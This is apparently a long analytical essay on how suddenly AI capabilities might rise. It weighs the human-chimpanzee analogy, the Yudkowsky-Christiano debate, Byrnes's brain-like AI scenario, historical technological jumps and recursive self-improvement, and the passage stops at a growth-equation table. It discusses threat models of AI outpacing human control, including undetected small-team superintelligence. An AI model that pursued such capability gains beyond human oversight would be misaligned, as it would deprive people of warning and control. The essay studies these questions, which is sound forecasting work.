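Neanderthals, Aztecs and British farmers all had brains much like those of the people who displaced them. The mental gap between humans and other apes is far wider. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about seven million years ago. Since then people have invented mathematics, nuclear weapons and spacecraft, while chimpanzees still live in African forests that people could clear. Some writers on AI conclude that a small change in the brain produced an enormous change in power, and that a small change in an AI system might do the same.

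Measured by neuron count, the biological change was unremarkable. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadruples from a rhesus monkey to a chimpanzee, and again from a chimpanzee to a human. (A common count of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 86 billion for humans makes the second increase closer to threefold.) The first increase brought a modest gain in intelligence, while the second produced the species that took over the planet. AI developers scale up in much larger steps. The language model GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters, or adjustable numbers, as its predecessor GPT-2. Perhaps most such steps will bring modest gains and one will bring a much larger gain.

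The essay also converts evolutionary time into AI time. Seven million years is 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and 1.4 percent of the roughly seventy years since AI research began is one year. The essay calls this comparison forced, and the result depends heavily on the starting point. Counting from the first primates, about 60 million years ago, gives eight years, while counting from the first life gives about seven weeks.

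### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky gave a more careful version in a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued from the number of abilities that people acquired together.

1. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else. No early human practised any of these, so natural selection can't have fitted people for them one by one.
2. People manage them with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting one another. The same machinery must therefore work far outside the tasks that shaped it.
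3. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. So a modest change to an ape's brain must be able to open up a huge range of subjects at once.
4. The space of possible AI designs may contain similar places, where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

If so, an AI could have nearly all the technology of its successor but almost none of the successor's effect on the world. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of human "brain tech" but less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. Nobody has measured the first figure, but he is surely right that impact doesn't rise in proportion to how similar the designs are.

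In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope describes and rejects another version of the argument, which is about learning. The argument is that evolution built brains slowly, and people then gained abilities much faster than evolution could have added them. By analogy, training might produce something inside an AI that improves much faster than training can improve it.

### What evolution selected for

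Christiano accepts that humans rose abruptly, but attributes this to what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building on the knowledge of earlier generations. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at all of these, but selection for them was weak. Even among humans, a person who teaches the next generation gains little from it, although the group gains a great deal. Once such skills gave a reproductive advantage, they could improve quickly.

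*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The company seems to have made a huge leap, but only because it had overlooked an obvious improvement for so long.

Christiano thinks AI developers are unlikely to be so careless, because they optimise directly for usefulness. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, they will make it as soon as they can, probably in a crude form first. In *arguments about fast takeoff*, he says he expects AI to cross any threshold of universality, or general-purpose ability, well before it transforms the world.

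He also put a limit on how much the comparison with apes can prove. His account of evolution predicts an abrupt rise of humans even if intelligence has no special threshold. Someone who gives that account an even chance of being true should therefore consider the abrupt rise at most twice as likely with a threshold as without one. If they began with 20 percent confidence in a threshold, they should end with no more than 33 percent.

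Yudkowsky replied that this was an argument from ignorance. He said it rested on the difference between AI's circumstances and those of apes, and on an assumption that progress is smooth by default. He granted that the curve of progress should look somewhat different when people aim for general ability. GPT-3, for example, already had a shallow understanding of many subjects, which no animal has. But evolution had already produced a deeper kind of generality, and he saw no reason why developers would find it only after shallower systems had spread through the whole economy.

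He is right that a change of incentives doesn't guarantee smooth progress. But the evolutionary record shows only that a general design exists, not that it arrived in one step. Brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that *Homo erectus* probably had language and reached most of the Old World without inventing mathematics. All the intermediate species are extinct. If some had survived, the difference between apes and people would look much less like a jump.

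### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and whether AI developers will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. Christiano's reply works best if both answers are yes. Ngo was 50 percent confident of a yes to the first question and 30 percent to the second, which gives a 15 percent chance of both if the two are independent. Even so, he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the argument was speculative and only a small part of the evidence.

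On the first question, he considered three reasons why other animals have so little culture.

| Main reason | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced culture is not very useful without human-level general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may rise abruptly once other skills are good enough |
| It would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Christiano is right about evolution |
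| It is too complex to acquire without those other skills | 15% | AI may gain important skills quickly once it has the prerequisites |

The second reason has some support, because language is useless to an animal with nobody to talk to, and listeners need some protection against lies. But Ngo points out that altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps first among relatives. If a little culture would have helped chimpanzees so much, it is odd that culture didn't start the same way.

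On the second question, he doubts that researchers are much better than evolution at spotting what they have missed. AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Such an oversight may matter more now, because if developers find a way to use computing power more effectively only after they have built far more computers, the jump will be larger than if they had found it early. Developers also can't always train for the ability they want, so they may optimise for tasks that are easy to measure and hope that wider skills follow, which is similar to what happened to early humans.

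But Ngo also gives an important reason to expect smoother progress in a footnote. An animal has to do everything for itself to survive, so an ape with half the skills for science gets little benefit from them. An AI with half the skills for a job can still be worth building and selling, because people can do the other half. This is true even if the underlying ability has a threshold.

### Was there a human revolution 50,000 years ago?

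Archaeologists also disagree about whether modern behaviour appeared suddenly or gradually within *Homo sapiens*. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, has argued that people in Africa looked modern long before they behaved in a fully modern way. In his account, a genetic change about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain, perhaps by completing the capacity for language. Art, ornaments and carefully shaped bone tools then became common, and modern humans spread across the world.

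If Klein is right, this is a better precedent for Yudkowsky's view than the split from chimpanzees, because a single small change would have transformed a species that already had large brains and a long history. But the proposed change would have left no mark on the skull, so archaeologists can't test it with fossils and have to judge it by what people made.

In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the supposed signs of the revolution appeared in Africa at widely separated places and times. They dated blades and ground pigment to about 280,000 years ago, shellfish gathering and long-distance transport of stone to about 140,000, and barbed bone points to about 90,000. In their view, people developed modern behaviour piece by piece in Africa and later took it to Europe, where the record looks like a revolution because it begins with immigrants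 who already had these skills.

Klein disputed some of the early dates, including those of the bone points. But excavators at Blombos Cave in South Africa have since found engraved ochre and shell beads from about 75,000 years ago, well before his proposed change. Genetic evidence also makes a late mutation harder to defend. The ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from other populations more than 200,000 years ago, and their descendants have the same capacity for language and art as everyone else. A decisive mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to spread to all these populations long after they began to separate.

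The piecemeal account is better supported. It doesn't exclude an earlier threshold, since the capacity for modern behaviour could have existed long before people had much use for it. But in that case, tens of thousands of years passed between the new ability and most of its effects.

### How much of the gain came from culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes much of human success to knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after eating nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people knew how to make safe. The explorers' brains were as good as anyone's, but they didn't know all the steps for preparing it.

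In 2004 Henrich modelled how such knowledge grows or disappears. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but results vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally a learner does better than the teacher. In a group of *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill grows only if this is positive. When α is 8β, a group needs about 1,700 learners to avoid losing the skill. If copying improves so that α is 7β, about 600 are enough. A group of 1,000 would lose the skill in the first case and improve on it in the second, although the difference in learning ability is small.

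Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have abandoned bone tools and some other technologies after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Other researchers dispute this explanation, and the model relies on strong assumptions, including that everyone knows who is most skilled. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* uses experiments by Lewis and Laland to give a simpler reason for a similar effect. If each person copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, a chain of copies breaks after ten attempts on average. At 95 percent it breaks after twenty, and by the same arithmetic, at 99 percent it would break after a hundred.

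These results help reconcile the two sides. A modest biological improvement can take a population across a threshold, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, without making individuals vastly cleverer. But crossing it need not cause a jump in skills. In Henrich's model, skills grow very slowly just above the threshold, and faster only as the population increases. This fits the long delay in the archaeological record. Our species is about 300,000 years old, but it has farmed for only about 10,000 years and built nuclear plants for less than a century. The later gains came without any known improvement in the brain.

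Language models got the benefit of culture much earlier in their development than humans did. Developers trained even weak models on a large share of what people have written, so AI can't repeat the human leap from almost no accumulated knowledge to thousands of years of it. But there may be another threshold: if AI systems could learn reliably from their own work and pass everything they learned to millions of copies, they might accumulate knowledge far faster than people do. How suddenly that happened would depend on how well the first such systems did this.

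### A simple core of intelligence

AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks the important threshold lies outside language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human brain contains a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as one nearly uniform learning algorithm in about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it have to fit in a small genome. People have learned to farm, prove theorems and fly to the Moon with the same basic design.

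In his view, language models lack this core, and developers compensate with enormous amounts of data, computing power and engineering. He predicts that language models will never be able to start a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He thinks a system with the core could, and that it might need a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train leading language models in 2022.

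Byrnes expects most of the research on brain-like AI to come before anyone outside the field takes notice. Language models imitate human writing, which gives them impressive abilities early. A brain-like system would have to work up to human understanding from scratch, much as the program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Few people would pay attention to it until it could do something that language models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished. Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A team of fifteen could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is also his upper estimate for how long the change would take. At the lower end, a single training run could be enough.

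This break doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Self-improvement could shorten the last part, but Byrnes thinks an AI good enough to do first-rate AI research would already be good enough at everything else. Governments would get almost no warning. They could watch every large data centre and still miss a small group with a few chips.

Much of this depends on Byrnes's judgement of how hard it will be to finish an algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. He acknowledges that profitable technologies rarely appear long after they could have, though he offers wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. The cortex proves that a compact design can learn a very wide range of things, but it doesn't show how many separate discoveries researchers would need to reproduce it, or how well the system would work with only half of them.

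### Replies to Byrnes

In a reply to the post, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he expects incomplete versions of any new method to come first and to run on very large computers. Someone with a huge cluster would probably have used a less efficient version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, or train it to imitate people more than brains do. Even a simple idea can take years to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which took years of work.

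He also questioned the example of AlphaZero. He estimated that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. That is a lot if the first skilled version already needs the largest computers available, but not if it runs on one graphics card. So this disagreement is about how efficient the new method would be when it first worked.

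Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time, the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are twenty such parts, researchers might find a few, build a mediocre AI and then need years to find the rest. Someone else pointed out that engineers improved the steam engine step by step, but a person who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in the same position. Byrnes agreed that a partial system would work badly at first, but said it would not impress anyone until it was almost complete.

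Greenblatt gave a 3 percent chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 advanced AI chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He gave about a 10 percent chance to a smaller jump, in which a breakthrough brings at least two years' worth of progress at once before AI can fully automate AI research. Byrnes's scenario is an extreme case, so someone who rejects it can still think a large jump is possible.

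Language models have improved a lot since Byrnes wrote, and people now use them for longer and harder work in programming and research. This counts against his expectation that they would remain ordinary productivity tools, like a better code editor, and fits Christiano's prediction that partial versions of general intelligence would be useful long before complete ones. But this progress can't rule out a better algorithm, and Byrnes has kept his position. In a note added in July 2026, he argued that the many small improvements in language models come largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and so are weak evidence of how a brain-like system would develop.

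Better language models would also change the break Byrnes describes. The more they can do, the smaller the step from the best existing AI to superintelligence, and the more likely they are to help find the missing algorithm or make it unnecessary. But they also raise the standard that a new method must meet before anyone notices it, so if he is right about the core, there could be less warning of the jump.

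## How often has technology jumped ahead of its trend?

Human-level intelligence evolved only once, so its history can't show how often progress jumps. Technology offers many more cases, and for some we have records of how fast, tall or powerful the best example was at each date. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts searched such records for sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that they found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at once.

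### How the researchers measured jumps

According to *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from people who responded to questions on Facebook and Quora or to an offer of a reward, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for measures with usable data and ended up with 37 trends (38 in their summary tables). They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

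They measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate, usually assuming that the metric had been rising by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage per year. They ignored jumps of less than ten years.

The largest of the ten jumps came from nuclear weapons. The measure is an explosive's power relative to the same weight of TNT, and the calculation goes roughly like this:

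1. Over about 1,100 years, the best explosives improved from about 0.5 to just under 2. That is slightly less than two doublings, so each doubling took at least 550 years.
2. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings.
3. Eleven doublings at 550 years each would have taken about 6,000 years.
4. Only a few years had passed since the previous record, so subtracting them makes almost no difference.

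*The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) gives this figure of 6,000 years, and AI Impacts later put it at about 7,000. If we instead assume that explosives had been improving by a fixed amount each year, the same data give a jump of about three million years.

Many apparent jumps only reflect a poor estimate of the earlier trend. The researchers therefore called a jump "robust" only if one of them judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. The Eiffel Tower, for example, was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure. But almost nothing had been taller than the Great Pyramid for more than four thousand years, which made the trend hard to extrapolate, so the researchers didn't count this jump as robust.

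These are the ten events that passed the test with jumps of over a century.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
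| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |

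AI Impacts also lists five robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. The Burj Khalifa was 90 years ahead of the trend in building height, and the Eiffel Tower was 54 years ahead of the trend for freestanding structures that still exist. Pellets that a rocket shot into space in 1957 were 35 years ahead in altitude, and the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, was 19 years ahead in airspeed. The fifth jump was the warship HMS *Warrior*.

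Grace expects further work to correct many details, but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

### Why the count is too high

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one robust jump of over a century. This would probably be too high an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that people thought might contain jumps. AI Impacts calls the frequency a loose upper bound for similar trends, though it studied some trends over fairly short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.

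The results also depend on the choice of measures. Four of the ten events are about how fast people could get something across the Atlantic, partly because the researchers happened to study three such trends.

Large jumps were also much more common in trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, than in trends that measured its main performance, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Eleven of the 16 feature trends had a large jump, compared with none of the six performance trends. One explanation, in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. If that's right, an AI's overall usefulness should jump less often than its score on a narrow task.

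A jump often comes with a lasting change of pace. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Progress can also speed up greatly without a jump. After jet engines arrived, the average annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 mph to 164 mph, but no single record was ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

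### A less selective survey

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. He read about each one, usually on Wikipedia, and decided that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the 50 technologies. He guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four, or 8 percent of the 50.

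An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects shared eight technologies. Sempere had classed seven of them as plausibly big jumps, and AI Impacts had found robust jumps of over a century in three. If the same proportion held for all of Sempere's big jumps, about five would meet that standard, close to his guess. But the researcher also pointed out that some of the categories were very broad. A field like robotics contains dozens of trends, so it is much more likely than any single trend to include a jump.

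Sempere's survey is better for estimating how often jumps happen, but AI Impacts' data are better for checking whether a jump really happened. Sempere counts printing as a big jump, while AI Impacts found that the price of books had already fallen by a similar amount when paper replaced parchment. The clearest effect AI Impacts found was on the rate of book production, which doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards.

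### Can anyone find a jump, or a smooth curve, by choosing the measure?

The most serious objection to these counts is that they depend on what people measure and over what period. The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, was about 400 years ahead of its time by weight. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere measured it by length and got about 40 years, since a longer passenger ship didn't appear until 1899. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate for two centuries, and by an extrapolation of that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

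The same problem affects records for travelling round the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of the trend if we count the hours saved, and 27.5 years ahead if we count how many times the record halved.

A commenter on Sempere's survey thinks this makes the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress almost useless. With enough hindsight, someone can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly, as even the number of coronavirus cases did. The commenter would rather ask whether the change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, and gives the example of large ships as seen from Tokugawa Japan. European and American engineers had developed steamships over decades, but officials in Edo Bay faced them suddenly in July 1853, when an American squadron sailed in.

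I. J. Good or Vinge could hardly have used such a test to make a forecast, because it depends on who is watching. But it does take into account how much warning people had, which the counts leave out. The counts are still useful when a jump appears under most reasonable measures, or when someone chose the measure before knowing the result.

Another difficulty with counting in calendar years is that the faster the trend, the larger the improvement required to get a given number of years ahead of it. On a slow trend, a modest improvement can amount to a century of progress. If some measure of AI doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would require 30 doublings, or a billionfold gain, on top of the trend. A 64-fold gain overnight would count as only two years, so AI Impacts would have ignored it.

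### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a sudden change in technology. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960. The jump was so large because splitting an atomic nucleus releases vastly more energy than rearranging the atoms in a chemical explosive. A nuclear chain reaction also dies out unless there is enough material to sustain it. Engineers therefore couldn't start with a weak nuclear bomb and improve it a little each year.

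The jump was sudden, but the work behind the bomb took years. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* says physicists generally believed a bomb was plausible by about 1939. A team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942. The United States built huge plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium, and by August 1945 it had used nearly all their output on one test and two bombs. The project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The people of Hiroshima had no notice of a weapon that physicists had thought possible for about six years.

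Grace distinguishes this jump from another nuclear example that people use in debates about AI, in which a reactor goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as engineers add fissile material. That change involves a feedback loop inside one machine, and it would have been just as abrupt if explosives had improved gradually.

The atomic bomb raised the power of a single weapon more abruptly than it lowered the cost of destruction. Air forces could already destroy cities. In March 1945, about 300 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed roughly 100,000 people. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that during the war, and probably for several years afterwards, a nuclear explosion cost about as much to produce as an equally powerful conventional one. Even including the cost of the whole wartime project, atomic bombs were about as expensive per death as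 firebombing. By 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred, they were about ten times cheaper.

The atomic bomb immediately made it possible for a single aircraft to destroy a city. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, though historians dispute how much this was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet Union's entry into the war against Japan. The wider political effects took longer. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but this didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates the start of mutual assured destruction, in which each side could still devastate the other after being attacked, to the late 1950s. By then both sides had hydrogen bombs and were testing intercontinental missiles.

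### Jumps that changed little

Most of the other large jumps had much smaller effects. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds. It ran at a loss for years before a company bought it to lay telegraph cables. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. German troops used it to bombard Paris from 75 miles away in 1918. But its shells carried little explosive, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun could barely hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that armies could have built such a gun earlier but had no good reason to.

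Some of the most important technologies, by contrast, produced no jump that the researchers could find. Penicillin didn't cause a sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a fairly effective, though much more unpleasant, drug. So the size of a jump is a poor guide to a technology's importance, and an AI a century ahead of the trend on some test might matter less than one slightly better at ordinary work.

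### Does a worse version usually come first?

In the 2018 essay that proposed his doubling test, Christiano bases his case for a gradual takeoff on the claim that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to build than a better one. If many people want the invention and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. So before anyone has AI that could transform the world, there should be AI that is a bit slower, more expensive or less reliable, and it should already have changed the world a great deal.

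The first half of this argument, that first versions tend to be terrible, has a lot of support. The transatlantic cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed within about a month. A ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they made sense mainly at coal mines.

These examples are less helpful for the second half, because a version that bad may have little effect on anyone, even if it warns experts that something better is coming. For most people, the important change may begin only when the technology is good enough to use, and by then it may be improving quickly.

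The argument also fails where a technology needs some minimum to work at all. A half-finished transatlantic cable carries no messages, and a bomb with half the necessary uranium doesn't produce a nuclear explosion. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are probably the best counterexample, but thinks there were unusually strong reasons for that jump to be abrupt.

Progress can also look sudden on one measure when a technology must first reach a minimum on another. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record-breaking ocean liners of 1909. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, so it had no effect on the transatlantic speed record. Over the next 16 years, aeroplanes gained both speed and range. The first to cross the ocean without stopping was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record jumped even though aeroplanes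 had been getting faster for years.

The intercontinental missile is a similar case. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so the first one to succeed was bound to be much faster than any aeroplane. It cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks people could have predicted the jump by following the progress of shorter-range rockets.

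An AI might likewise improve steadily at each part of a job but be unable to replace the worker until it could do every part reliably without supervision. Job losses would then jump, though anyone tracking the AI's reliability could have predicted it. Christiano's argument therefore works best for abilities that are useful even in small amounts and that developers compete openly to sell.

### How long old technologies last

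Even when an invention arrives suddenly, people can take decades to replace what they already have. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, makes this case in *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). Thomas Newcomen built his first steam engine in 1712 to pump water from a mine, but American factories still got about half their power from water wheels and turbines around 1870. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and didn't reach half until about 1920.

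Factory owners had good reasons to wait before switching to electricity. Their steam engines still worked, and an electric motor brought only modest savings if it just turned the same shafts and belts. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which was easier in a new factory.

The Haber process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, also spread slowly. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* reports that production of a rival nitrogen source, calcium cyanamide, didn't peak until 1945, about thirty years after the Haber process reached industrial scale.

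AI could spread faster than these technologies, since a company can install new software without rebuilding its factory. Companies would still have to reorganise their work and decide whom to hold responsible for mistakes. Slow adoption would protect jobs more than it would protect human control, because a government or army that adopted AI early could gain a great deal of power while most of the economy still worked in the old way.

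### Growth modes and the Industrial Revolution

The record of the whole economy is a useful check, because it combines all these technologies and can't be a narrow measure that somebody picked for its jumps. Robin Hanson studied it in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divided human history into periods of roughly steady growth. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years once farming had spread, and every 15 years or so in the industrial era. (The doubling time of 25 years quoted earlier is for the present, when growth is slower.)

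Growth became about 250 times faster in the first transition and 60 times faster in the second. If a third transition sped up growth by a factor in this range, an economy that doubled every 15 years would begin to double every three weeks to three months. Although this growth would be extremely fast, Hanson counts as a gradualist, mainly because he expects the whole economy to speed up together, with no single AI project pulling far ahead.

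Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the same history also fits a theory with no separate modes. In *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed that more people produce more ideas, and that for most of history better technology mainly allowed more people to survive. The growth rate of the population should then be proportional to its size, *P*:

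(1/*P*) × d*P*/d*t* = *aP*, where *a* is a constant.

Under this rule, every doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so the population would become infinite after 2,000 years. One unchanging rule can produce a long period of near-stagnation followed by what looks like an explosion.

Kremer found that population growth had roughly followed this pattern until recent times. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. This fits his theory, though four regions are a small sample and they differed in many other ways.

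Such curves can fit an accelerating trend for a long time, but they eventually fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about a decade, as parents in richer countries chose to have fewer children. The curve for the size of warships predicted infinitely large ships in the late 1860s, but actual sizes fell below the curve before then.

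Hanson's and Kremer's theories differ on whether the growth rate jumps. The data can't really settle this, because most figures for population and output before about 1500 are educated guesses. Even growth during the Industrial Revolution, which is much better documented, is still disputed. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per person grew by about 1.6 percent a year between 1801 and 1831, a rate at which it would double in 44 years. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later revised this to about 0.5 percent, which raises the doubling time to about 140 years.

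Crafts and Harley got the lower figure partly because they gave less weight to cotton and other fast-growing industries, which were still a small part of the economy. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that national totals don't show how much had changed in people's work, in particular regions and in the use of women's and children's labour. Both sides could be right, because a spinner could lose her living to a machine within a few years while the national statistics barely changed.

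### A base rate for AI

AI Impacts estimates that an average trend in its collection had a 0.1 percent chance per year of a robust jump of more than a century's progress. Sempere gets about the same figure by rounding his 8 percent of technologies up to 10 percent and giving each of those a 1 percent chance of jumping in any year. At that rate, a given trend has about a 2 percent chance of jumping over twenty years.

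For AI, Sempere raises his estimates to a 30 percent chance that it is the kind of technology that jumps, and a 2 percent chance of a jump each year if it is. Together these give about a 10 percent chance of a jump over twenty years. He says he based the adjustment on his experience as a forecaster, not on a principled method. AI Impacts is more sceptical that AI is a special case. It thinks the chance of a jump is usually quite low, and finds the arguments that human-level AI would be different uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

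Rates per year could understate the chance of a jump in AI, which is moving much faster than most fields in the sample. An alternative is to measure the share of all progress that came from jumps. In AI Impacts' trends, jumps of over a century's progress contributed about 14 percent on average. If human-level AI is a point somewhere along a scale, there would be a 14 percent chance that such a jump carries AI past it. The selection of trends inflates this figure as well. Sempere found such jumps about a quarter as often as AI Impacts did, so a proportional correction would reduce the figure to 3 or 4 percent.

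A reasonable starting estimate for one measure chosen in advance is therefore between 2 and 14 percent, probably towards the lower end. If there were twenty important measures of AI, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of jumping per year, the chance that at least one would jump within twenty years would be about 33 percent.

The estimate covers only jumps of more than a century ahead of trend, but a much smaller jump could surprise people in a field that doubles every few months. It also doesn't cover how fast AI will improve if it stays on trend. People did the research in every case behind these figures, and Sempere notes that his probabilities might no longer apply once machines do it.

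## Could AI that improves AI cause a sudden break?

The case for treating AI as an exception goes back to I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left people far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

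Researchers now call this process *recursive self-improvement*. AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. This may or may not lead to an *intelligence explosion*, which is rapidly accelerating growth in ability. Suppose one machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, that successor designs one that is 5 points better still, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, and the pace depends on how long each one takes.

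### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of the process use some version of this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>

*A* is a measure of how capable or efficient AI is, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it is rising, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *r* sets how much an improvement in AI speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed proportion, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. On a graph, the curve then climbs towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

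The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>1−*r*</sup> times as long as the one before it.

| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold rise) | When *A* becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years | Never |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | After 7.7 years |
| 2 | 17 hours | Just under 2 years | After 2 years |

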